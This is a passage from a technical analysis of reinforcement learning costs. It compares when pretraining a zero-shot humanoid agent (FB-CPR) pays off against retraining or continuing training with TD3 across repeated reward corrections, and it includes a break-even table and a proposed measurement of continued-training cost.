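The illustrative table below gives the number of corrections at which the totals with and without pretraining are equal, if pretraining takes 3, 10 or 30 full runs. All amounts are in full runs. The query itself counts as zero, but in some rows the designer has to fine-tune the policy after each query.

| Alternative to pretraining | Fine-tuning after each query | Pretraining takes 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
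|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run for each reward | None | 2 | 9 | 29 |
| Continued training, 0.5 per correction | None | 4 | 18 | 58 |
| Continued training, 0.2 per correction | None | 10 | 45 | 145 |
| Continued training, 0.1 per correction | None | 20 | 90 | 290 |
| Relabelled data, 0.5 for each reward | None | 5 | 19 | 59 |
| Fresh run for each reward | 0.44 | 4 | 17 | 53 |
| Continued training, 0.2 per correction | 0.1 | 21 | 91 | 291 |
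| Continued training, 0.2 per correction | 0.2 or more | Never | Never | Never |

The relabelling row compares only compute, on the assumption that both routes use the same stored data. The 0.44 figure is the earlier estimate for fine-tuned one-step FB policies.

The break-even number of corrections depends as much on what the designer would do without pretraining as on how much training pretraining takes. If pretraining takes ten runs, the break-even number is 9 when the designer starts again after each correction, but 90 when the designer continues from the old policy, which takes a tenth of a run. The amount of training needed for fine-tuning can matter even more. If fine-tuning takes as much training as continuing from the old policy, pretraining saves nothing on each correction and never breaks even.

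With three corrections, about as many as in the one-hour reward design study, pretraining has to take less than the equivalent of four full training runs to beat even training from scratch each time. For an automated search over 40 rewards, pretraining could take up to 40 full runs and still be worthwhile, but only if the search would otherwise train every policy in full. The Gran Turismo search used shortened trials and took the equivalent of only about five full runs in total.

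Sharing one pretrained agent among several projects helps most when the alternative is to continue training an existing policy after each correction. Suppose each correction takes a tenth of a full training run. A single project with 30 corrections then uses four runs, including one for the first policy. Ten projects with three corrections each make the same number of corrections but use 13 runs if every project has to train its own first policy. Pretraining that takes ten runs would use more compute than continued training in the first case and less in the second.

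### Paying for a lower return

All these figures are calculated as if a zero-shot policy were as good as a trained one. A designer can correct for the difference by setting a minimum return and training a policy in the ordinary way whenever the zero-shot policy falls below it. If the minimum is half of TD3's return, FB-CPR falls short on 16 of the 45 humanoid rewards. Pretraining plus 16 TD3 runs takes 510 million reported steps, 62% less than 45 TD3 runs. If the minimum is 85% of TD3's return, only ten zero-shot policies meet it, and the total rises to 1.08 billion steps, 20% less than 45 TD3 runs.

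Continued training looks better in this comparison, since it would take 294 million steps in total if each of the 44 changes took a fifth of a run. The designer could also combine the two methods by continuing from an earlier trained policy whenever a zero-shot policy fails. With the lower standard, that takes 150 million steps: 30 million for pretraining, 30 million for the first full run and 6 million for each of the other 15 runs. A fifth of a run is probably optimistic here, because these rewards differ from one another far more than most corrected rewards differ from the originals. Learning a handstand starting from a walking policy may take as long as learning it from scratch.

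The designer could also use the zero-shot agent for every trial, then train one policy in full on the final reward. The designer uses most policies only to find the next fault, but the last one stays in use, so any loss of return recurs for as long as the robot works. Training that policy in full removes the zero-shot agent's shortfall and adds only one run. If pretraining takes the equivalent of ten runs, the total with pretraining equals the total without it after 10 corrections instead of 9.

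The alternative to this plan takes less compute if its trial runs are short rather than full. If each trial takes a fifth of the compute of a full run and the project also ends with one full run, pretraining that takes as much compute as ten full runs breaks even only after 49 corrections. In both plans, the final agent may behave differently from the trial agents. With FB-CPR, for example, a reward that leaves out posture can look sound because the agent tends to move naturally, and the fault may appear only when TD3 trains on that reward at the end.

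A weak policy can also increase the number of corrections. If the humanoid fails to hold its hand at medium height, the designer may not know whether the reward or the agent caused the failure, and may change a reward that was correct. The formulas assume that every route needs the same number of corrections, k. At 20 minutes of human work per correction, five needless changes would take 100 minutes, which is longer than many robots need for a fresh run.

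### Measuring a real sequence

The humanoid study used a fixed list of rewards and trained TD3 from scratch on each one, so it does not show what a series of corrections would have required. Studies that followed a series of changes, such as those on ITERS and OpenAI Five, did not include a zero-shot agent.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a correction, because it resembles adding a term to a reward that already works. They combined a reward for walking forwards with each of nine rewards for holding the arms in a certain position. They weighted the two parts because the arm rewards also favour standing still. FB-CPR averaged 74% of TD3's return on the nine combinations (range 59% to 87%). With both hands at medium height, it earned 78% of TD3's return while walking but only 33% in the original standing task. Part of the improvement may come from the walking term,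 which the agent can satisfy even if its hands are in the wrong place.

The number most clearly missing for the humanoid is t, the amount of training needed when continuing from an existing policy. The list already contains pairs of rewards that would help measure it, such as walking forwards at a speed of 2 and at a speed of 4. Training TD3 on the slower speed and then continuing on the faster one would show how much of a fresh run this saves. Repeating this with an added arm position would give a second estimate. Pretraining the small agent would break even in compute after about 3 corrections if t were half a run, and after about 26 if t were a twentieth of a run.
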